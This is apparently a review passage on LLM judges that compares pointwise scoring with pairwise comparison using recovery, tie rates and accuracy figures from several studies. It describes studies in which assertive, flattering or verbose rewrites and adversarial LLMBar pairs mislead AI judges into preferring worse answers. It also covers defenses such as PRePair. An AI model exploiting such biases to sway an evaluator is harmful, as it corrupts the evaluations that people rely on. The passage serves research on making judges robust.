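In one of Landesberg's examples, the four candidates are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice is worth 0.7425 on average, so the most that selection can gain is 0.1575. A judge that picks the second-best candidate ends up 0.0425 below the random average, which is a recovery of −27%. If the top two had been worth 0.90 and 0.89, the same mistake would have lost only 0.01. Recovery reflects this difference, although both mistakes would count as one wrong choice in a simple count of correct choices.

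Landesberg averages the values across prompts before dividing, so a prompt counts for more when its candidates differ more. The judge's recovery in the main test was 21.0%. Other figures in the paper imply that, on average, a random choice was worth about 0.76, the judge's choice 0.78 and the best choice 0.85.

If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and there are no ties, recovery should equal the within-prompt correlation. With a correlation of 0.27, an answer that the judge scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, 0.27 standard deviations above average in quality. The same proportion applies to the answer the judge scores highest, so recovery should be 27%. Landesberg attributes the lower actual recovery to complications such as the judge's 67% tie rate.

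The relationship held up fairly well when Landesberg tried five judges on about 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tie rate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

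### The same pairs, scored and compared

Landesberg then compared two ways of judging 7,000 pairs of answers. In one, the judge scored each answer separately, and the scores decided the winner. In the other, the judge saw both answers and named the better one. It could declare a tie, but was instructed to do so only if the answers were indistinguishable.

The tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. With two candidates, a right choice has a recovery of 100% and a wrong one −100%. A recovery of 61.2% therefore means the judge was right about 81% of the time, when pairs with a bigger difference in quality count for more. The 21.1% from separate scores corresponds to about 61%.

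Most of this gain seems to come from the pairs that had tied. Comparison picked the better answer in 78.5% of those pairs and the worse one in 21.5%, a recovery of 57%. Since 59.8% of all pairs had tied, they would account for about 34 points of the 40-point gain if they differed in quality about as much as the other pairs. They probably differed somewhat less, so their true share is likely lower. Still, the result resembles what Wang and colleagues found with GPT-4o, where much of the advantage of pairs came from breaking ties.

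The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy control pairs, which raise these figures. The control pairs can't explain the fall in ties, because even if all the remaining ties were among the other 6,500 pairs, only 4.2% of those would be tied. They could have a larger effect on recovery, since pairs with a wide difference in quality count for more. When Landesberg added the misleading chatbot's answers to the main test, recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2% and the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the close candidates apart. The 61.2% is therefore probably a little high for close pairs.

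Breaking ties helps only if the tiebreaker is related to answer quality. Landesberg adjusted the five judges' scores to fit the reference scores better. An adjustment that kept each judge's ranking raised the overall correlation by 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, since the same answers stayed on top. Another adjustment that also used answer length broke many ties and added 2.6 points of recovery, but the scores then matched the reference less often on which of two answers was better.

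Scoring each answer several times is a more promising alternative to comparison. With one score per answer, two or more candidates tied for the top score on 99% of 500 prompts. Averaging five scores per answer cut this to 29% and raised the share of correct choices from 48.4% to 51.4%, but took 20 calls per prompt instead of 4. Rescoring only the two leading candidates, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls. These small gains suggest that the uncertainty hidden by a single score contains only part of the information the judge gets from seeing both answers.

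### Two tests with four candidates

A judge that compares well in pairs should be useful for choosing among four, but Landesberg's two tests of this had opposite results.

The first used comparisons that Landesberg already had for 3,741 of the prompts and combined them with a **Borda count**, which gives each candidate points for its wins and chooses the one with the most. Recovery was 51.3%, compared with 20.7% for separate scores. The Borda count chose the best candidate on 40.8% of prompts, compared with 31.8% for separate scores.

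The second test was a full round robin, with six comparisons per prompt. This time separate scores did better:

| Test | Judge, as named by Landesberg | Size | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | GPT-5 | 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Incomplete Borda count | GPT-5 | 3,741 prompts | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Full round robin | GPT-4.1-mini | 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |
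| Full round robin | GPT-5 | 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The round robin also used more tokens than separate scoring, 2.4 times as many for GPT-4.1-mini and 2.1 times as many for GPT-5. Landesberg simulated a smaller version with only four comparisons per prompt. Its recovery was 14.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and 73.2% for GPT-5, still below separate scoring. Landesberg calls this version "token-matched", but it seems to match separate scoring only in the number of calls. At GPT-4.1-mini's average number of tokens per comparison, four comparisons per prompt would use about 319,000 tokens, while separate scoring used 199,000.

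### Why the results conflict

The round robins were very small. For the main result with 5,000 prompts, Landesberg gives a 95% confidence interval from 18.8% to 23.2%, or about 2 points either way. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a comparable interval would be about 16 points either way with 100 prompts and 25 points with 40. The differences between formats were 14 and 11 points. Both formats used the same prompts, which makes the differences a bit more trustworthy than these intervals suggest, but chance could still account for them.

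The results look noisy in other ways too. Recovery from GPT-4.1-mini's separate scores was 26.2% here but 43.6% in the test of five judges, a bigger difference than the one between formats. Both judges also did better with four comparisons than with six, although more comparisons should usually help.

The Borda count has a different weakness because nearly all of its 3,741 prompts lacked some of the six comparisons. Only one of the 5,000 prompts (0.02%) had a complete set. A candidate that never appears in a comparison can't win any points, so the result depends on which pairs were available. If those pairs included the best candidates more often than they would by chance, the count would look better than it should. Landesberg treats the test as exploratory, which seems right.

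The way of combining verdicts probably matters less. Counting wins discards the margins, and six calls per prompt covered each pair in only one order, so the round robin couldn't average out position bias. But if each comparison were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the best of four candidates would win all three of its comparisons on 51% of prompts. Counting wins therefore doesn't explain a recovery as low as 12.3%. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on those 100 prompts must have been poor, or the sample unlucky.

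GPT-5's recovery from separate scores varied widely across the three tests. It was about 21% on pairs and in the Borda count, but 79.8% in the round robin. Its recovery from comparisons was fairly consistent for such different tests, at 61.2% on pairs, 51.3% in the Borda count and 68.6% in the round robin.

### Why GPT-5 scored 21% and then 80%

Landesberg doesn't explain this jump. It's far too large to be chance, even with 40 prompts.

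The earlier paper offers a likely answer. Landesberg and Narayan collected the separate scores from GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that cost about one-sixteenth as much as GPT-5. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores. Landesberg's 2026 paper describes the judge as GPT-5 at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. But according to Landesberg and Narayan, GPT-4.1-nano offered that setting when they ran their experiment and GPT-5 didn't. If the 2026 paper reused the stored scores, the 21.0% came from GPT-4.1-nano.

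Other results in the 2026 paper fit this reading. When Landesberg tested GPT-4.1-nano under its own name, with GPT-5.2 supplying the reference scores, its overall correlation was 0.49 and its within-prompt correlation was 0.29, close to the 0.47 and 0.27 of the supposed GPT-5. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, had a recovery of 52% in the same test, and GPT-5.2 had 69.4% in the test of five judges. It would be strange for GPT-5 to do so much worse than its smaller version. GPT-4.1-nano's recovery of only 2% in its own test fits less well. Neither paper makes the connection, so it remains an inference, but it is the best explanation available.

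If it's correct, the 67% tie rate would describe GPT-4.1-nano, and a strong judge would tie much less often, as GPT-5.2 did at 24.8%. The meaning of the matched-pair result would also depend on which model made the comparisons. If GPT-4.1-nano did both jobs, the gain from 21.1% to 61.2% shows how much a weak judge can benefit from seeing two answers together. If GPT-5 made the comparisons, the gain mixes the effect of the format with the effect of switching to a much better model, and these numbers don't show how large each effect is.

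The reference scores may also favor separate scoring in the round robin, the one test where GPT-5 did better scoring answers separately. Landesberg and Narayan produced the reference scores by having GPT-5 score each answer once, alone, at a temperature of 1, which leaves some randomness in the result. They did not use people's votes. If the round robin used the same reference scores, then GPT-5's separate scoring repeated almost exactly the procedure that had produced the "right" answers, and its 79.8% would largely measure how well GPT-5 agrees with itself. Comparing two answers is a different task, so its results would naturally agree a little less with the reference scores, even if it were better at finding the answer that people prefer.

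Comparison may help judges that often tie and do little for judges that rarely do, but the evidence is mixed. The GPT-5 results and the tie-breaking in the matched pairs fit this pattern. GPT-4.1-mini does not, because it tied on 57.8% of pairs in the test of five judges and still did worse with a round robin. Testing a few hundred more prompts against human preferences would settle much more than testing another 40 scored by GPT-5.

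### Testing a judge on close candidates

Landesberg advises developers to first decide what the scores are for. Overall agreement may be enough for ranking whole chatbots. For choosing among answers to one prompt, developers should measure the within-prompt correlation, the tie rate, recovery, and how often the judge picks the best candidate.

A judge should be tested on candidates as similar to each other as the ones it will face in use. In most best-of-N systems, all the candidates come from one model, so they are very similar. Landesberg tested this on 24 prompts, with four answers to each from a single Llama model. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The exact figure means little with so few prompts, but the contrast is still a good reason to distrust a high correlation from a test with candidates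 that are easier to tell apart.

Landesberg suggests that choosing among four answers becomes useful in practice at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The table behind this threshold seems to overstate recovery. It lists a recovery of 25% at a correlation of 0.17, while the judge in the main test had a recovery of 21% at a correlation of 0.27. The simpler rule that recovery roughly equals the within-prompt correlation fits the five judges better.

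Pairwise comparison needs its own test before a developer pays for it, with the same number of candidates as in actual use, because a good result on pairs may not hold for fours. The test also needs a large enough sample. When Landesberg estimated recovery from reference scores for about 500 prompts, the interval ran from 17.3% to 29.1%. A sample of that size would be enough to detect a 40-point gain like the one in the matched pairs, but not a difference of a few points.

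Some systems send difficult prompts to a stronger judge or a person. Landesberg advises against using the margin between the top two scores to find these prompts, because on 500 prompts the margin had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much a second opinion would have improved the choice. Asking the judge for a range around each score worked better, with a correlation of 0.26. When a quarter of the prompts could get a second opinion, choosing those with the widest ranges achieved 26% of the possible improvement over random selection, compared with 5% for the margin.

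## Answers with appealing but irrelevant features

A judge that compares two close answers nearly always finds some difference between them. This is useful when the difference matters, but sometimes one answer only sounds more confident or is longer. Two groups of researchers tested whether such features mislead judges more easily when the judges compare answers.

### The same content in a different tone

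Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had a language model rewrite answers in three ways that shouldn't affect their quality. Assertive rewrites sound confident and authoritative, prolix ones use longer and more complicated language, and sycophantic ones are extremely polite or flattering. The model had to keep every fact and number, including wrong ones. In one example, a chatbot answers an arithmetic problem about bus passengers with 15 instead of the correct 38. The 15 becomes "indisputable" in the assertive version, and the sycophantic version begins with thanks for an interesting problem.

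The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models, one small and one large from each family. For comparisons, they chose A, B or a tie, and Tripathi and colleagues combined the results from both orders of the responses. For pointwise scoring, the judges rated each response from 1 to 7.

On MT-Bench, Tripathi and colleagues had each judge choose between two answers, then rewrote the losing answer and asked the judge again. They counted a **flip** if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. They did not check whether either verdict was right.

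A second dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, has 400 questions with three formatting instructions each, such as a required keyword or bullet points. The judges were prompted to assess only whether an answer followed these instructions. The original and the rewrite were both meant to follow all three, so the right verdict was a tie.

| Judge | MT-Bench flips: scores | MT-Bench flips: comparison | IFEval-TweakSet ties: scores | IFEval-TweakSet ties: comparison |
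|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, about 35% of comparisons flipped, compared with about 9% of verdicts based on scores. The large judges were no harder to mislead than the small ones.

Some of the rewrites changed more than the tone. One question about Arctic weather must be answered without the words "yes" and "no". The original answer avoids both, but the assertive version contains "no place for the faint of heart" and "NO REAL WARMTH". A judge that gave these two answers the same score would have missed the violation.

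### Whether coarse scores explain the difference

Pointwise scores might flip less often than pairwise verdicts simply because they are coarse. Suppose a judge would give two answers 6.2 and 5.9 if it could use decimals, and rewriting the second in an assertive tone adds 0.4. In a direct comparison the verdict flips, because 6.3 beats 6.2. In whole numbers both answers get a 6 before and after the rewrite, so they stay tied. The tone affects the judge equally in both formats but changes only the result of the comparison.

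The tie rates make this a serious possibility. Tripathi and colleagues describe using mean scores, which should rarely tie, but they probably rounded the means, because 85–93% of the matched pairs tied. On IFEval-TweakSet, an answer that follows every instruction should also get a 7 to begin with, so a rewrite can't score higher. On MT-Bench, when two answers have equal scores, there is no losing answer to rewrite, and Tripathi and colleagues don't explain what they did with such pairs. If they counted these pairs as not flipped, that lowered the 9% figure.

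Another test counts against this explanation. Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them, then made only the worse answer more assertive. The two large judges' comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, while their scores stayed about as accurate as before. If tone influenced both formats equally, a gap between the answers large enough to still show in the scores should usually have shown in the comparisons too.

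This is good evidence that comparison made the judges more sensitive to an assertive tone, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between 35% and 9% comes from that. The study also had no neutral rewrites, which would show how often verdicts flip when the wording changes without becoming more assertive, prolix or sycophantic. In comparisons, the flip rates for the three features were almost identical (34.9% to 35.5%), so rewriting itself may have had an effect. A newer model rewrote answers from older chatbots and could have made some of them clearer. Close verdicts also change easily. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, rewording the judging prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of a small set of cases.

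A better measure would be how far an irrelevant feature moves the judge's unrounded verdict, relative to the effect of a real flaw. Suppose that in pointwise scoring an assertive tone raises the mean score by 0.3 and a broken instruction lowers it by 1.2, a ratio of 0.25. Suppose also that in pairwise comparisons between otherwise equal answers, the more assertive answer wins with a probability of 73%, and an answer that follows every instruction beats one with a broken instruction with a probability of 88%. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these probabilities to differences of about 1 and 2, a ratio of 0.5. The relative effect of tone would then be twice as large in pairwise comparison as in pointwise scoring, however coarse the published scores were. Tripathi and colleagues had the token probabilities needed for this calculation but reported only flips, ties and accuracy.

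Insensitive scores can also miss differences that judges are supposed to notice. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) tested changes in how strongly a model's answers emphasized certain values. Judges detected the changes when comparing answers, with win rates of 55–65%, but the strength of the intervention explained less than 3% of the variation in scores on a 0–10 scale.

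The same problem may have affected a leaderboard experiment by Tripathi and colleagues. They made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and had the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge evaluate them again. These chatbots rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons and moved less in one based on scores. But the score-based ranking apparently had GPT-4 among the bottom three of six chatbots, below the much weaker Alpaca-13B, so it seems to have been wrong despite being more stable.

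When a judge ranks three answers, one of them can also affect how it orders the other two. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 judges rank three answers, then replaced one answer and had them rank the set again. The other two answers switched order in 7–17% of cases.

### Answers that look good but ignore the instruction

Accuracy is a fairer test than flips because a judge that barely reacts to anything can't be very accurate. In *The Comparative Trap* (2025, first posted in 2024), Jeong, Park and colleagues measured accuracy on 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar. Zeng, Yu and colleagues introduced LLMBar in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). In each of these pairs, the wrong answer looks good but does something other than what the user asked. For example, one user wants an argument for new animal welfare legislation, and the wrong answer is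 a long, well-organized essay on environmental protection laws.

All five judges that Jeong and colleagues tested in both formats did worse when they compared the answers than when they scored each one separately. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 36.1%, well below chance, so it tended to prefer the wrong answer. GPT-4o's fell only from 87.8% to 85.9%, a difference of six pairs. Ties had little effect on these results because the pointwise scores were means.

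Jeong and colleagues think comparison draws attention to surface differences. In their example, an interviewer choosing between two engineers picks the more fluent speaker, although the other has better technical skills. Interviewing each candidate separately would keep the focus on the job's requirements. They cite research from the 1970s in which people comparing complex options simplified the task by using only part of the information.

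To see where the judge went wrong, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list strengths and weaknesses before choosing, then read 100 of its explanations for wrong verdicts. In 64, it correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose but gave the flaw too little weight. For the environmental essay, it noted that the text didn't focus on animal welfare legislation "as instructed", but picked it because it was more detailed. The exact share is uncertain because only two of the researchers read the explanations, and they focused on the weaknesses of the bad answers.

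The wording of the prompt also seems to matter. When Jeong and colleagues paraphrased the prompts, GPT-3.5's deficit in comparisons shrank from 16.3 points to 3.8. Having it write down criteria for a good answer before comparing raised its accuracy from 36.1% to 53.9%, slightly higher than when it scored answers one at a time. A judge can evidently compare answers much better if it is reminded of what the user asked for.

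Comparison can also have the opposite effect. In *Peering Through Preferences*, human annotators rated denser answers higher but preferred accurate ones when they compared pairs. In *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026), small judges assessed reasoning almost at random when they saw one example at a time, but did better when they saw two together. Both examples in a pair reached the right answer, but one had been produced with the help of a hint. Comparison may be most harmful when the worse answer is the more attractive one, as it is by design in LLMBar's adversarial pairs.

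### Judging each answer before comparing

Jeong and colleagues propose a method called PRePair, which adds separate analysis to pairwise comparison:

1. The judge reads the instruction and the first answer, and writes a short critique that identifies any serious failings. It doesn't give a score.
2. In a separate call, it does the same for the second answer.
3. It then gets both critiques and names the better answer. In the LLMBar version, the final prompt also contains the instruction and both answers.

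In one LLMBar example, a user asks for a paraphrase of the statement that AI is playing an increasingly important role in society. Answer A is the single sentence "AI technology is becoming increasingly essential in our world." Answer B is a paragraph about how AI is changing healthcare, finance and transportation.

In the plain comparison, the judge explains its reasoning and then chooses B because B adds context and detail. With PRePair, the judge first reviews each answer alone. It concludes that A is an accurate and concise paraphrase, and that B expands on the subject instead of paraphrasing the statement. With both critiques in the final prompt, it chooses A. The judge favored the extra detail when comparing B with a shorter answer, but treated it as a fault when checking B against only the instruction.

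The table gives accuracy in percent. Jeong and colleagues didn't report every combination.

| Judge | LLMBar adversarial: alone | Compared | PRePair | MT-Bench: alone | Compared | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 40.8 | 53.6 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4 | 48.6 | 70.8 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
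| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Jeong and colleagues report that PRePair improves average accuracy on the adversarial pairs by a relative 24.48% across six models. They seem to have divided each judge's gain by its accuracy in plain comparison and averaged the six results. These range from 50% for GPT-3.5 to 0.4% for GPT-4o, which got one more pair right. The relative figure gives the most weight to the judges that started lowest. In percentage points, the average gain is 11.1, from 59.5% to 70.6%.

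For most judges, PRePair only recovered the accuracy they already had when scoring each answer separately. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, with accuracy 9.4 points above its pointwise result. GPT-4 and GPT-4o remained slightly below their pointwise results.

In a control version, the judge critiqued each answer with both in view. GPT-3.5 scored 37.6% with this version and 54.2% with PRePair, while GPT-4o-mini scored 68.7% and 78.1%. Reading the answers separately therefore seems to help, at least for weaker judges. The control isn't perfect, because the printed prompts also differ in the final step, where only PRePair's repeats the answers.

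PRePair's main attraction on ordinary data is that it keeps most of the advantage of comparison. Its average on MT-Bench was 65.1%, against 66.3% for plain comparison and 55.1% for separate scores. But the scores on MT-Bench were whole numbers from 1 to 5, so ties may explain part of the gap between separate scores and comparison. Jeong and colleagues checked this with mean scores on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, and comparison still led by 3.6 to 12.3 points. On LLMBar's 100 ordinary pairs, however, the two formats were about equal, averaging 89.0% for separate scores and 88.8% for comparison across five judges.

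PRePair requires one extra call per answer to write a critique. For eight candidates, a round robin that shows each pair in only one order would take 8 critiques and 28 comparisons, since each critique can be reused in all seven of that answer's comparisons.

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested PRePair with 25 open models and found a similar but smaller benefit. Average accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 53.5% to 61.8%. It fell from 70.7% to 69.7% on MT-Bench, a drop that could be chance, and from 66.0% to 63.8% on a set of summaries written to specific instructions. PRePair had the best average of 15 judging methods over four datasets, mainly because it helped weak judges. For the strongest models, PRePair worked less well than a method in which the judge first wrote criteria and its own reference answer.

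### Newer and stronger judges

Jeong and colleagues found that the disadvantage of pairwise comparison shrank from 16.3 points for GPT-3.5 to 1.9 for GPT-4o. This suggests that current judges would lose little on the same pairs, although GPT-4o's nine-point loss on Chat Hard with pairwise scoring is a reason for caution. Small judges still make many errors on the adversarial pairs. In *VERA* (2026), newly trained judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters got 65% and 70% right in pairwise comparison.

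Other tests from 2026 looked for a preference for longer answers in comparisons, with mixed results:

- *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that Gemini and Llama judges preferred answers with added filler, a Claude judge preferred shorter answers, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All of them recognized when a longer answer was better because the shorter one was incomplete.
- *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) covers 15 judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its list of judges biased toward elaborate answers includes Gemini and DeepSeek models but not GPT-5.1 or any Claude model.
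- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, but used only one judging prompt and warns against generalizing.

These results show that the bias depends on the judge. Determining whether comparison makes it worse would require scores for the same answers judged alone.

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, compared pointwise and pairwise scoring on recorded and synthetic speech instead of text. They paired clips with identical copies made 6 decibels louder. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the louder clip in 61.6% of comparisons, counting ties as half, but its separate scores didn't change significantly. People also preferred the louder clip, 61.2% of the time, so the model may have shared a human weakness.

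The judges differed more from people when one clip contained a longer, more elaborate sentence with the same meaning. Five judges preferred the elaborate version 70.7% of the time on average, compared with 54.7% for human listeners. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length lowered its preference only from 70.1% to 69.5%. Scores given to each clip separately showed no consistent advantage for the elaborate sentences.

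Coarse scores explain part of this difference. One of the specialized speech judges gave every louder clip the same whole-number score as the original, but preferred the louder clips in comparisons. Huo and colleagues also tested a scalar reward model that scores each clip alone on a continuous scale, and its scores also changed with features unrelated to how natural the speech was. It gave significantly lower scores to quieter versions of the same clips, and its scores fell further when a clip had a second of silence at each end.

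## Grading against a fixed standard with other answers in view

Some uses of a judge, such as filtering data by a threshold, require a grade and not just a winner. A judge with a detailed rubric describing what earns each grade should be able to grade an answer without seeing another. Three studies tested what happens when the judge is shown other answers too.

### How native an answer sounds, in 47 languages

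Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, collected 6,423 prompts in 47 language varieties, including several kinds of English and Spanish, with two chatbot answers to each. People graded every answer from 1 (major failure) to 5 (excellent) on one of four qualities:

- fluency
- tone
- localized tone, such as the right level of politeness for the country
- localized factuality, such as correct details about a local holiday

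At least three annotators graded each pair, using rubrics for each type of question. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Eight language models then graded about 1,770 of the pairs with the same kind of rubric, under three conditions. In the first, the judge saw one answer. In the second, it saw one answer and three graded examples, covering low, middle and high grades. In the third, it saw both answers to the prompt but no examples, and graded each answer. It could give both the same grade.

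One of the two main measures was Macro-F1, which shows how well a judge recognizes each grade. Take the grade 4. Precision is the share of the judge's 4s that people also graded 4, and recall is the share of people's 4s that the judge found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 values for the five grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. Suppose people give 40 of 100 answers a 4, and a judge gives all 100 a 4. The judge matches the human grade 40% of the time. Its F1 is 57% for grade 4 but zero for every other grade, so its Macro-F1 is 11%.

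The other measure, preference accuracy, compares the two grades in each pair. The judge is correct if its grades produce the same winner as people's grades, or if both produce a tie. A tie from the judge therefore gets either full credit or none, unlike in the tests that counted it as half correct.

| Judge | Macro-F1: alone | Alone, with examples | Both answers | Exact grade: alone | Both answers | Preference: alone | Both answers |
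|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1 | 31.2 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 43.2 | 40.5 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.5 | 35.5 | 37.5 | 37.9 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.3 | 23.3 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 29.6 | 39.9 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.9 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 36.0 | 43.1 | 37.4 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.6 | 32.8 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 56.3 |
| o3 | 26.5 | 27.9 | 35.4 | 34.4 | 37.3 | 45.1 | 58.7 |
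| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 29.6 | 37.6 | 36.3 | 40.9 | 42.9 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 38.5 | 38.1 | 44.5 | 41.7 | 59.2 |
| Average | 26.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 | 35.9 | 40.2 | 41.5 | 56.8 |

Seeing both answers raised Macro-F1 by up to 12.4 points and preference accuracy by up to 18.0 points. It helped every judge more than the worked examples did, although only the examples came with correct grades. The examples helped judges use the scale but barely improved preference accuracy.

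Whitehouse and colleagues explain the gain by anchoring, meaning that the other answer gives the judge a point of reference. Their test without rubrics fits this explanation. Removing the rubric lowered Macro-F1 by an average of 4.3 points for judges that saw one answer, but by only about 1 point for judges that saw two. Every judge had a higher Macro-F1 with two answers and no rubric than with one answer and a rubric. Apparently, another answer to the same prompt is a more useful reference for a judge than a rubric.

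### Where the grades themselves improved

The exact grades improved by 4.3 points on average, much less than the headline measures, and Llama-3.1-8B's got slightly worse. Macro-F1 probably rose more because judges that saw one answer mostly gave the same few grades, like the lazy judge above, and seeing a second answer made them use more of the scale.

The results also differ by quality. These are averages over the eight judges:

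| Quality | Exact grade: alone | Both answers | Preference: alone | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 38.2 | 43.6 | 38.6 | 56.2 |
| Tone | 40.0 | 43.7 | 54.0 | 66.7 |
| Localized tone | 35.9 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 61.6 |
| Localized factuality | 27.9 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 39.5 |

For localized factuality, showing a second answer improved the ranking by 11 points but did not change the accuracy of the grades. Five of the eight judges gave fewer exactly correct grades than before. This makes sense if the judge doesn't know the local facts. When two answers disagree about a Swedish food stall, the judge may guess which is more plausible without knowing whether the better one deserves a 3 or a 5.

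Ties may account for part of the gain in preference accuracy. When answers were graded separately for localized factuality, accuracy was below the one third expected from picking a win, a loss or a tie at random. This would happen if a judge often gave both answers the same grade when people preferred one. The judges also wrote their grades as text, so the test doesn't show how much it would have helped to use the mean of the score distribution, which worked well for Wang and colleagues.

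A gap remained after training. Whitehouse and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one version of Qwen3-4B to grade single answers and another to grade answers in pairs. The pairwise version gave the exact grade 46.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the single-answer version, and its preference accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 39.9%. But its training reward included a bonus for ordering the answers correctly, which wasn't available for single answers, so the two versions weren't trained in quite the same way.

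### People saw both answers too

The human annotators also saw both answers when they graded. A weak answer may have made a decent one look better to them, and a judge that sees the same pair is more likely to reproduce their grade. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the comparison swaying the judge as it swayed the annotators, rather than from the judge applying the rubric more accurately. To separate the two effects, other annotators would have to grade each answer alone.

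Another limit of the data, and a more important one for using the grades, is that each prompt had only two answers. Each answer always appeared beside the same alternative, so the test couldn't show whether its grade would change beside a different one.

One later result suggests that a judge grading answers side by side can rank them correctly and still overstate the difference between them. Whitehouse and colleagues used a judge's grades to train a small language model, then showed people and a second judge its old and new answers together, in ten languages. The second judge's average grade rose from 3.36 for the old answers to 4.22 for the new ones, more than twice as much as people's, which rose from 3.31 to 3.67. Showing the answers together may not be the cause, since people saw the same pairs, and a model trained on one judge's grades may have picked up habits that other judges also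 overrate. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that judges reward a caricature of native style.

### The same answer among right and wrong ones

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) changed what the judge saw alongside an answer while keeping the answer the same. They were interested in systems where several language models discuss a question and a judge may see the discussion as well as the final answer.

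The main test used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model answered in one to three sentences, read the views of six people the researchers had invented and named, and answered again. The six people all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split three and three. Judges then rated the truthfulness of the model's final answer from 1 to 5, once with only the question and once with the six views also in the prompt "for context".

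Unlike in *MENLO*, the judge rated only one answer, and the other views were short opinions that the judge was not supposed to grade. Still, any systematic change in the rating has to come from showing those views alongside the answer. The *MENLO* data couldn't isolate that effect.

Raw ratings from different judges are hard to compare, since one judge may be stricter than another. Guerra and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that estimates these differences together with the effect of the six views. It gives each rating a tendency:

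tendency = α × (θ − β) + γ × d

Here θ is the quality of the answer, β is the judge's severity, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only when the judge sees the other views. The value of d is +1 if they are all correct, −1 if they are all wrong and 0 if they are mixed, and γ is the judge's sensitivity to them. Four cutoffs then turn the tendency into a rating from 1 to 5. The chance of a rating above a given cutoff follows the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model:

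P(rating above cutoff) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(tendency − cutoff)))

A positive γ means that the judge rates an answer higher when the answers shown with it are correct and lower when they are wrong. A negative γ means the reverse, which looks like a contrast effect, where an answer seems better when its neighbors are bad.

The unit of γ isn't a rating point, so it helps to translate it. Take an answer that has a 50% chance of getting a 4 or 5 when the judge sees it alone. The formula gives these chances when the judge also sees six other views:

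| Judge | γ | Among correct views | Among wrong views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.637 | 65% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.008 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | −0.096 | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.172 | 46% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.237 | 44% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.327 | 42% | 58% |

Mistral is nearly twice as likely to give the same answer a good rating in one setting as in the other. The effect on the two OpenAI models is small, though Guerra and colleagues fitted them separately and warn against comparing the effect sizes directly. The average γ of the four open-weight judges is nearly zero (+0.02), so a developer who averaged their ratings would see no problem.

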